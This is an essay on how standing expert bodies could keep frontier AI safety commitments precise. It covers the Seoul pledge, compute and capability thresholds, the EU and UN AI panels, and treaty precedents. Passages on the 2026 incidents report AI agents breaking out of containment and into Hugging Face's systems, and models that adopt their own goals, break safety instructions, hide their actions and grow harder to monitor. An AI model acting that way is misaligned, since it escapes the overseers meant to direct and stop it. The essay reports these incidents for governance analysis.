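# How standing technical bodies could keep frontier AI commitments precise

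## What standing technical bodies do and how AI commitments lose precision

A standing technical body is a permanent group of experts attached to an agreement to define, measure or revise its technical terms. Governments have used such bodies for decades where a promise depends on changing science, as with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments and companies now make similar promises about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), but few of those promises have a technical body to support them.

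### The Seoul promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that the British and South Korean governments announced. The developers promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The quotation is from AGORA's archived copy of the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

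Most of the key terms in that promise lack an agreed meaning. The signatories did not say how many deaths, or how much damage, make a risk "severe", or how often a safeguard may fail and still count as adequate mitigation. They did not specify who decides whether a risk is "deemed" intolerable, and the developers agreed only to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They set no level for "intolerable", though each developer was to explain its own thresholds and give examples. The meaning of "frontier AI" also shifts over time, because the pledge covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model can drop out of that definition when a better one appears, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

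These words matter because the signatories also promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls promises of this form "if-then commitments", in which a developer commits to a specific response if a model reaches a set level of capability. If nobody can tell whether the model has reached that level, the obligation to respond never takes effect.

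The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China. Others joined later, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, bringing the total to twenty. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

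Each developer was to publish a safety framework containing its thresholds by the next AI summit, in France. By late 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight, including every Chinese signatory, as having failed to honour the commitment. Little had changed by mid-2026. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, covers nine leading developers. Five of the seven that had signed the pledge had published a framework, while Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, had not.

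Four developers that did publish, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have since weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach a red line, in some cases because competitors might not pause too. Several of them endorsed the option of a joint pause in 2026. The Future of Life Institute noted that their proposals did not define what would trigger the pause, what would lift it or who would adjudicate.

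More voluntary pledges have followed the Seoul one. Six American companies signed an accord at the White House on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It commits them to independent audits and "robust internal controls" (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), but "robust" is no more exact than "severe". In December, several developers agreed to ten more principles, named after Dumfries House in Scotland (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

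### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

A threshold is a stated level at which a duty begins. Thresholds differ in what they measure, and *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions.

A risk threshold combines the probability of a harm with its severity. In a well-known example that the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flew ten million hours a year would have one such failure per century on average. No AI developer had published anything comparable by late 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, read all twelve frameworks and found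 none that expressed tolerable risk in terms of both severity and probability.

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. OpenAI's framework has one for AI that improves AI: the line is a generational improvement in models in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. (The label itself is not quite settled. Schuett and colleagues told their respondents that a capability threshold covers capabilities together with adequate safeguards, and warned that other people use the term for capabilities alone.)

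A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". An American executive order, since rescinded, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

Nobody can yet measure the risk from frontier models, which makes it hard to set a risk threshold, even though one would seem the natural choice for parties who care about harm. In discussions summarised by the OECD, participants pointed out that frontier models are new and keep changing, that past incidents are few, and that a general-purpose system can do damage in too many ways to list. Some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss thresholds. That is a fair argument for starting work on risk estimates, but nobody has those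 estimates yet.

Agreements therefore fall back on a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for the danger. Capability is one step removed from harm. Testers can observe whether a model will walk a novice through a laboratory procedure, but not how many people will try to misuse it. Compute is two steps removed, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider can check the estimate. Each step weakens the link to the danger. One respondent to a public consultation that Schuett and colleagues ran described compute as "a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks". Developers can also game a proxy by finishing just under the threshold. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

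### Four ways a commitment loses meaning

Sometimes a commitment is imprecise from the start because nobody defined its terms. Most developers' frameworks contain thresholds such as "meaningful uplift" but don't specify how much uplift is meaningful. Uplift is the extra help a model gives someone with a task such as building a weapon.

Parties may also accept the same idea but measure it differently. xAI sets its misuse threshold at more than one hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chemical attack that killed five hundred people and caused little other harm would therefore meet xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's.

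A fixed numerical threshold can become outdated as technology improves. With more efficient training methods, a developer can stay below 10^25 FLOP and still build a model as capable as those the European legislators had in mind.

Finally, the party bound by a term can rewrite it. Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI that substantially sped up AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024 rates. The next version of the threshold kept "substantially" but dropped the figure and the dates.

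AI companies often rewrite their policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later. The Seoul signatories had said that their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that they explained the changes in public. Anthropic published a long explanation when it removed its promise to pause unilaterally, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for Google DeepMind's and xAI's changes.

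Thresholds for a fast-moving technology have to change, and a developer may learn that an early one was badly drawn. But an outsider usually cannot tell whether a revision corrects a mistake or backs away from the commitment, because the same company wrote the old term, wrote the new one and profits if the new one is looser. Law can make this worse by giving developers a reason to keep their terms vague. California's SB-53 lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, and it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

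### What a standing technical body can do

The case for a standing technical body is that it can revise a term without being bound by it. But such a body could do several jobs, which require different skills and different amounts of power.

| Job | Question for the experts | Example from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing science | How large is the danger, and how sure is anyone? | How much do current models help a novice to produce a pathogen? |
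| Defining terms | What does a word in the agreement mean? | How much help amounts to "meaningful uplift"? |
| Proposing limits | Where should the duty begin? | Which test result should require stronger safeguards? |
| Ruling on cases | Did this party cross the line? | Does a model count if it passes the test only with an expert's prompting? |
| Inspecting | Do the facts match the party's report? | Did the developer test the same model that it released? |

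A body that only assesses science needs good researchers and published evidence, and its members can disagree in public without much harm. An inspector needs access to a company's secrets and the right to enter its premises. Defining a term is often more than clerical work, because a definition of "uplift" may determine which companies must stop.

Proposing a limit is different because it means judging how safe is safe enough. Participants in the OECD discussions stressed that any answer contains value judgements, which a precise-looking probability can hide. Experts can estimate how many more people a looser limit would endanger, but they have no special authority to say how many is acceptable. This is one reason to leave the final decision to a political body, the meeting or council of the parties. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, expert panels advise and governments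 decide. The European Union and the United Nations have also set up advisory expert panels for AI.

Some more familiar institutions do some of the work of a standing technical body. A one-off commission gathers experts, reports and disbands. Its definitions may be excellent when published, but nobody is left to revise them or to say whether they cover a case the commissioners did not foresee. A standards organisation, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is permanent and revises its texts. However, it writes them for anyone who wants to adopt them, and it does not answer to the parties to a particular agreement or decide whether one of them has kept its commitments.

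Unlike the other two, a regulator has legal power over companies. It can demand documents, order a firm to stop and impose fines. A standing technical body normally has no such power of its own; it tells the parties, or a regulator, what a term means and whether the evidence meets it. The distinction is less clear once a technical body starts to inspect or issue binding rulings. It is clearest in cross-border agreements, where no single regulator has authority over all the parties but they still need a common way to interpret the text.

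### Whom experts trusted to set thresholds in 2024

The fullest record of expert opinion on who should draw these lines is a survey from September and October 2024, a few months after the Seoul summit. Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. The 166 people who took part rated up to 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The team also ran an open consultation alongside the survey, with 45 participants.

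On who should set thresholds, the experts gave these average scores:

| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academia, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The arrangement the experts liked least is close to the one the Seoul signatories adopted, in which each company sets its own thresholds with outside input. The experts probably disliked it because of conflicts of interest. The statement that such conflicts can influence the process scored 1.54, second in the survey only to the demand that outsiders be able to verify thresholds (1.56). For verification, respondents preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state actors (0.89) or the companies (0.79).

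The experts were more certain about who should set thresholds than about what to base them on. They agreed that capability thresholds should rest on threat models (1.05), which are accounts of how a capability could lead to harm, and gave weaker support to studies of how much a model improves human performance (0.61). They gave lukewarm support, around 0.6 each, to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion, precedents from other industries and cost-benefit analysis. They were neutral (0.00) on whether crossing a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule such as a ban on deployment, mainly because they did not trust current methods of estimating risk.

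Compute divided respondents more than any other subject. They agreed that nobody should use a compute threshold alone to decide that a system poses unacceptable risk (1.20). But people in the private sector leaned slightly against using such thresholds to pick out systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79).

The statement that thresholds should be "future-proof" scored 1.47. Schuett and colleagues took "future-proof" to mean updated often, though they conceded that respondents may have read it as robust to change. If respondents did mean frequent updating, the result supports a permanent body, because frequent updating is hard to arrange without a group that keeps meeting.

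The survey is still weaker support for a standing technical body than the scores suggest. Nearly a third of those who gave a location lived in the United States, and no question covered whether thresholds were a good idea. The panels respondents favoured were also broad groups of interested parties, including companies, rather than small bodies of technical specialists. Respondents chose among five short descriptions, none of which specified whether the panel would be permanent or whether governments could overrule it.

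## The expert bodies that frontier AI has in 2026

Governments have set up two permanent panels of AI experts since the 2024 survey. The European Union's Scientific Panel helps enforce the AI Act, and a United Nations panel assesses the science for all member states. Both panels can only advise officials. Two older arrangements, the International AI Safety Report and a network of government testing institutes, rest on political statements rather than law.

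### The EU Scientific Panel

The panel's legal basis is Article 68 of the AI Act, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, set the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The panel can have at most 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission appointed all 60 on 1 June 2026, as it reported in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and 49 of the current members are. The Commission says most of the 60 work in academia.

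The panel mainly serves the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It advises the office on whether a model belongs in the "systemic risk" class, which brings extra duties for the developer. It also helps build the tests and benchmarks that measure what models can do. National authorities can ask the panel for help, and individual members may carry out model evaluations, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

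The panel can therefore suggest how to define a term or where to set a limit, but the Commission decides. The Commission also has the power to change the Act's compute threshold.

The Commission controls much of the panel's routine work too. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly run the secretariat. The Commission chooses who works on each task after consulting the panel's chair, and it may appoint two contributors and a rapporteur to lead the work. It pays these experts only for tasks the AI Office requested.

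### How a qualified alert works

Members of the panel may decide at any time, without a request from the Commission, to prepare a qualified alert, which is a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. Under *Article 90* of the Act, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class.

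The alert must give a contact point at the developer, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons. It must also include anything else the panel considers relevant, such as information members have gathered themselves. The Act does not require a test result or any other particular kind of proof.

A simple majority of the panel's members must approve an alert, which means at least 31 votes when all 60 seats are full. The Commission set this requirement because an alert could have consequences for the developer. The panel then sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure interface. The office has two weeks to evaluate it and decide whether to use its powers. The office can demand documents from the developer, request corrective measures or have the model evaluated under *Article 92*, if necessary by independent experts with access to the source code. It must inform the AI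 Board, where the member states sit, before acting. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

The Commission must therefore consider an alert, but it need not do anything further. The two-week period can also run longer, because the office may ask for more information and the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives.

Alerts could be most useful for models that fall below the Act's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can still classify such a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. It considers factors such as the model's number of parameters and registered users.

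Suppose a developer finds an efficient way to train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, and outside testers find that it breaks into computer networks as well as much larger models do. Panel members could draft an alert based on those tests. If 31 of them approved it, the AI Office would have to look at the case, and the Commission could then designate the model. Its developer would have to assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, just as if the model had crossed the threshold. An alert can therefore lead the Commission to regulate some models that fall below an outdated threshold, without anyone having to change the threshold.

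The procedure's main weakness, however, is access to evidence. To obtain a company's internal documents, a rapporteur must ask the AI Office, with authorisation from at least a third of the panel's members. The rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without the documents, and the office can refuse, for instance because the request is disproportionate. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors may read the documents, so most of the members who vote on an alert would have to rely on their colleagues' account of them.

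The rules on openness are also uneven. The AI Office must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but the European Commission's regulation does not require it to give reasons when it closes an alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material. It is unclear whether these include alerts, so the public might never learn that the office had received one and closed it.

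### The EU panel's first six months

In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on alerts to supervise AI models from August 2025 until it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. But the panel had no members for ten of those twelve months. Applications closed in September 2025, and the Commission did not announce its choices until June 2026.

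The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. It also discussed whether models can still be monitored and the prospect of AI that improves itself.

After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the two companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. This is the clearest example so far of the panel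 influencing enforcement, which it did through ordinary advice rather than an alert.

The second regular meeting, on 23 November, was the first that the panel held in person. The AI Office described its first enforcement actions and invited members to suggest topics for future work. The panel then discussed the scope of its initial work on several subjects:

- evaluations
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks
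- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

The European Commission's account of the meeting records no decision on a definition, a test method or a threshold. It also mentions no qualified alert, although that does not prove the panel has never issued one.

The incidents have also exposed a gap in the definitions that the AI Office must enforce. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act exempts most research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The panel could advise on technical questions, such as what it means for a model to escape, but the Commission and, ultimately, the courts decide how far the law reaches.

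Companies still partly control other definitions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, points out that developers decide for themselves what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. This would make developers' claims easier to compare, but "safe" could still mean something different at each company. The Scientific Panel, whose tasks include helping to develop evaluation methods, could go further and recommend that every developer use the same method.

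### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. In March the members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also sits on the EU panel, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

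The panel must write an annual report for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. It may also publish briefs on subjects it chooses and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. UN officials cannot review or approve its findings.

The mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not include setting thresholds. According to its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the panel is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It could estimate how much a given model helps a novice to make a pathogen, for example, but it could not tell governments how much help should trigger a ban. The panel synthesises existing research, does not cover military uses of AI, and has no right to demand documents from a company.

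The preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, a few days before the Global Dialogue's first full session in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), it covers seven areas, from the science of AI and its economic effects to security, human rights and child safety. The panel found that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. This makes it harder to base a threshold on proven harm. The panel plans to update the report during the year.

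A body that only assesses science still has to define its terms, and other people may adopt its definitions. The UN panel's definition of AI draws on earlier ones from the OECD and the EU AI Act. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the new wording separates AI systems from the people who design and train them. Elsewhere in its report, the panel names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. Salvaggio worries that the definition will influence policy for years. It has no legal force, but legislators could later copy it into law.

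In September the panel published its first thematic brief, about an incident that summer. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

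The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more deeply concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. This is more specific than most of the terms in the Seoul pledge, but it is not yet precise enough to serve as a threshold. The definition gives no number for "reliably", so it is unclear whether people have lost control of a model that ignores one stop command in a thousand. It is also unclear whether an incident counts if people eventually ended it, as they did in this case.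 A technical body could settle both points by specifying a test and a failure rate.

The September brief shows that a standing panel can respond to events within months, and another brief followed in November. The EU panel took up similar incidents in October. The two panels' roles complement each other. The UN panel can publish a view that every government can read, but it cannot make a company answer questions. The EU panel has published little so far, but it can help write questions that the Commission has the legal power to ask.

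### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older than both panels. Governments agreed to support it at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Bengio chairs it, and the British government provides the secretariat. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, with advice from representatives nominated by about 30 countries and several international organisations. The contributors have no fixed terms because the report is a recurring project rather than a body with members.

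It covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage those risks, which is a narrower subject than the UN panel's. It makes no policy recommendations. Its writers cannot make others adopt their definitions or trigger any action, although they have helped spread useful vocabulary, such as "if-then commitments". In late 2025 they began publishing short updates between editions because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report.

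### The network of government AI institutes

Several governments have institutes that run their own tests of AI models. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched a network to connect these institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has no founding treaty, and each institute has only the powers that its own government gives it. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

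The network's joint tests so far suggest that two institutes testing the same model may get different results unless they first settle the details of the test, which matters in practice for any agreement. In the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. They examined its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make up facts when answering from a supplied text. They reported that small differences in method could affect the scores, as could the techniques testers used to make the model run more efficiently.

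A second exercise, in 2025, tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages. The automated graders varied in reliability and did not always agree with human reviewers on whether an answer was safe. The third exercise, later that year, tested AI agents. One group of institutes looked at fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another at cybersecurity. They focused on how to run such tests rather than on the scores, because the methods were still new.

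These exercises are good evidence that a threshold needs an agreed test procedure as well as a number. They are weaker evidence of how much institutes would disagree in a serious case, because none of them tested whether a model had crossed a danger threshold that would oblige its developer to stop, and no company had money at stake in the result.

### What the existing bodies can do

| Body | Define a term? | Propose a threshold? | Trigger action? |
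|---|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel | Advises on classification and test methods | Advises; the Commission decides | Partly: the AI Office must consider an alert within two weeks |
| UN panel | Only for its own reports | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Only for its own text | No | No |
| Network of AI institutes | Members can agree on shared test methods | No formal power | No; each institute depends on its own government |

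Two of these bodies already assess the science for a worldwide audience, so a new body for frontier AI would not need to start that work from scratch. In the EU, the AI Office can also investigate a developer, and the Commission can decide whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

No existing body can settle the meaning of a term for developers and governments in different parts of the world. None is responsible for defining "severe" in the Seoul pledge or for proposing a single capability threshold for all the signatories, and none can rule on whether a signatory has crossed its own threshold. The EU panel comes closest, but it advises on one law, and that law does not govern models that a developer keeps out of the European market.

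Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October 2026, twenty other countries had signed an initiative led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU supports it, while the United States opposes international regulation of AI. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. In November, according to Uuk, a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to back Canada's proposal. A monitoring body would still need agreed definitions before it could report that a developer had breached a limit.

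## Deciding who may change a definition or a threshold

The expert bodies governments have set up for AI can do little more than advise. Anyone designing a stronger one must first decide how much its experts may settle on their own. There are four broad levels of power, which differ most in what happens when the political body does nothing.

| Power of the experts | Result if the political body does nothing |
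|---|---|
| Advice on request | The old term stays, and the experts may never have looked at it |
| A right to propose | The old term stays, but governments have a new one in front of them |
| Proposals that take effect unless rejected | The new term replaces the old one after a deadline |
| Decisions in force at once | The new term applies from the first day |

If a technical body can only advise or propose changes, a government that prefers the old term can keep it by stalling. When the body's proposals take effect by default, that government has to gather enough objections before a deadline to block them.

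Decisions that take effect immediately are common within countries. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can ground a type of aircraft with an emergency directive that binds operators as soon as they receive it. Such decisions are rare between states, although one draft AI treaty would give its technical body an emergency power lasting 30 days. Most agreements give experts less power than this, and some add a fast procedure for governments to decide themselves.

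### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaty gives its experts little power and its parties a strong vote. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel studies substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals and what they cost. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, the panel presents technical information and makes recommendations if the parties specifically ask for them. But it "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy", and it may not judge the merit of any country's regulations.

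Suppose the parties ask whether refrigerator makers could stop using a chemical within five years. The panel can report that two substitutes exist, that they would add 5% to the price of a refrigerator, and that factories would need four years to convert, but it cannot tell the parties to ban the chemical.

Specialist committees, each with about twenty experts, do much of the detailed work. The panel may attach comments to their final reports but must forward them without changing the substance. Every report must also reflect minority views. These rules make it harder for anyone to soften an awkward finding before governments read it.

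The parties can then tighten a limit through an adjustment, a change to existing controls that binds every party without new ratification. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) gives the procedure:

1. Expert panels assess the evidence on which the parties will base their decision.
2. The secretariat sends the proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
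3. The parties try to reach consensus and vote only as a last resort.
4. The depositary, which keeps the treaty's official records, notifies all parties of the decision.
5. The adjustment takes effect six months after that notice, unless the parties have chosen another date. It binds even those that voted against it.

To pass by vote, an adjustment needs the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. If 90 developing and 30 other countries voted, an adjustment would need 80 votes. The developing countries could supply all 80, but the adjustment would still fail unless at least 16 of the other 30 supported it.

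The 1987 treaty had a different safeguard, which required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. This gave the biggest users the most power to block a change. Weighting votes by computing power in an AI agreement would have the same effect, and might let one or two states veto any change.

Adjustments have greatly tightened the limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. The last step in the original *Montreal Protocol* limited each industrialised country to 50% of its 1986 consumption. In 1990 the parties agreed to end consumption by 2000. At Copenhagen in November 1992 they set limits of 25% from 1994 and zero from 1996, except for uses they agreed were essential.

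A country that consumed 100,000 tonnes in 1986 could have kept using 50,000 tonnes a year indefinitely under the 1987 text. After the Copenhagen meeting, it could use 25,000 tonnes a year in 1994 and 1995, and none after that. The new schedule became binding on 22 September 1993, about ten months after the meeting.

An adjustment can also change how the parties measure a chemical. They multiply its tonnage by its ozone-depleting potential, a score for the damage it does compared with a standard CFC. The Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered the score of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6, so 1,000 tonnes counted as 600 rather than 700.

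Adding a new chemical is slower because it takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted one in London in June 1990, but it did not take effect until August 1992. By the end of July 1993, 65 parties had ratified it. The Copenhagen meeting adopted another amendment alongside its adjustments, but the amendment needed twenty ratifications and could not take effect before 1994.

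The ozone parties agreed in advance to fast changes within subjects they had already accepted, but kept the right to refuse new subjects. An AI agreement could do the same. For example, lowering a compute threshold would be an adjustment, while extending the agreement from biological weapons to mass persuasion would require an amendment.

### Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats silence as consent to technical changes, but any member state can stop this automatic approval by objecting. Members first used the procedure to change the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals after the attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England, on 4 March 2018. The attackers used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed.

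The attack was illegal even though the nerve agent, a Novichok, was missing from Schedule 1, the treaty's list of chemicals under the tightest controls. The treaty's broad ban already covered the use of Novichok agents as weapons. The schedules list the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection, and they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty. The missing entry therefore mattered mainly for verification.

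An ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention is very hard to pass. A majority of all member states must vote for it, none may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. Article XV provides a simpler procedure for administrative and technical changes to the annexes, including every change to the list of chemicals. Some parts of the annexes cannot be changed this way, among them the rules for challenge inspections, which one state can demand on another's territory.

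The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents. The deadlines come from Article XV, and most of the dates come from the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

| Step | Deadline | Date | Days since proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| States submit the proposal to the OPCW's Director-General | None | 16 October 2018 | 0 |
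| The Director-General evaluates it | 60 days | 14 December 2018 | 59 |
| The Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, makes a recommendation | 90 days | 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Any state may object | 90 days | 9 April 2019 (Russia) | 175 |
| After an objection, the conference of all member states decides | Next session | 27 November 2019 | 407 |
| The Director-General notifies all states | None | 10 December 2019 | 420 |
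| The change takes effect | 180 days after notice | 7 June 2020 | 600 |

Of the 600 days, 232 passed between Russia's objection and the conference and 180 between the notice and the start date, together more than two-thirds of the total. Russia's objection alone delayed the change by roughly eight months. Without it, the change would have taken effect in about October 2019, a year after the proposal.

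Russia complained that the proposal covered just two chemical families, although Russia had submitted more than 300 pages on several hundred compounds. According to McLeish's *Use of novichok agents*, Russia also called the initiative politically motivated. The Council still recommended the proposal by consensus, but Russia formally dissociated itself from that consensus.

In November 2018, Russia had also proposed adding five groups of chemicals. The OPCW's technical staff concluded that the fifth group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and the Council did not recommend the package. Burundi objected to that outcome on the same day that Russia objected to the rival proposal, so both proposals went to the conference.

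In September 2019, Russia dropped the fifth group after talks with the three other sponsors. The conference then adopted both proposals by consensus, according to McLeish in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*. The final list includes a group of carbamates, nerve agents that British diplomats described as entirely unrelated to the chemical used in Salisbury.

The technical staff had no vote, but their written criteria gave the negotiators a basis for compromise. Russia could give up the one group that the staff had judged not to meet the criteria and keep the other four. Russia also had reason to compromise because the conference can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote. Two days after the Novichok decision, the same conference outvoted Russia on the budget by 106 to 19.

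This is still only one case. Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that the OPCW's Director-General called it the first update to the list in the treaty's history. A murder with an unlisted nerve agent had put unusual pressure on governments to act, but the listing still took effect more than two years after the attack.

An AI agreement could copy the arrangement that limited the effects of this delay. A general duty not to release a model that gives serious help with mass killing would always apply, and a technical annex would list the tests and scores that trigger inspection. Even if the annex fell out of date, a developer could not defend a plainly dangerous release by saying its model had passed every listed test.

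### Tacit acceptance at sea

Shipping treaties make it harder to block a technical change. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets rules on matters such as fire protection and lifeboats. Under its 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had actively accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none came into force that way.

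The negotiators of the 1974 version therefore adopted tacit acceptance, a rule by which a change takes effect unless enough parties object before a deadline. For most of the technical annex, governments adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote and set a deadline at least a year away. The amendment takes effect six months after the deadline unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. A state that objected in time is not bound by it.

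After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to require security plans for ships and ports. They adopted the rules on 12 December 2002. The period for objections ended on 1 January 2004, and the rules took effect on 1 July 2004, less than 19 months after adoption.

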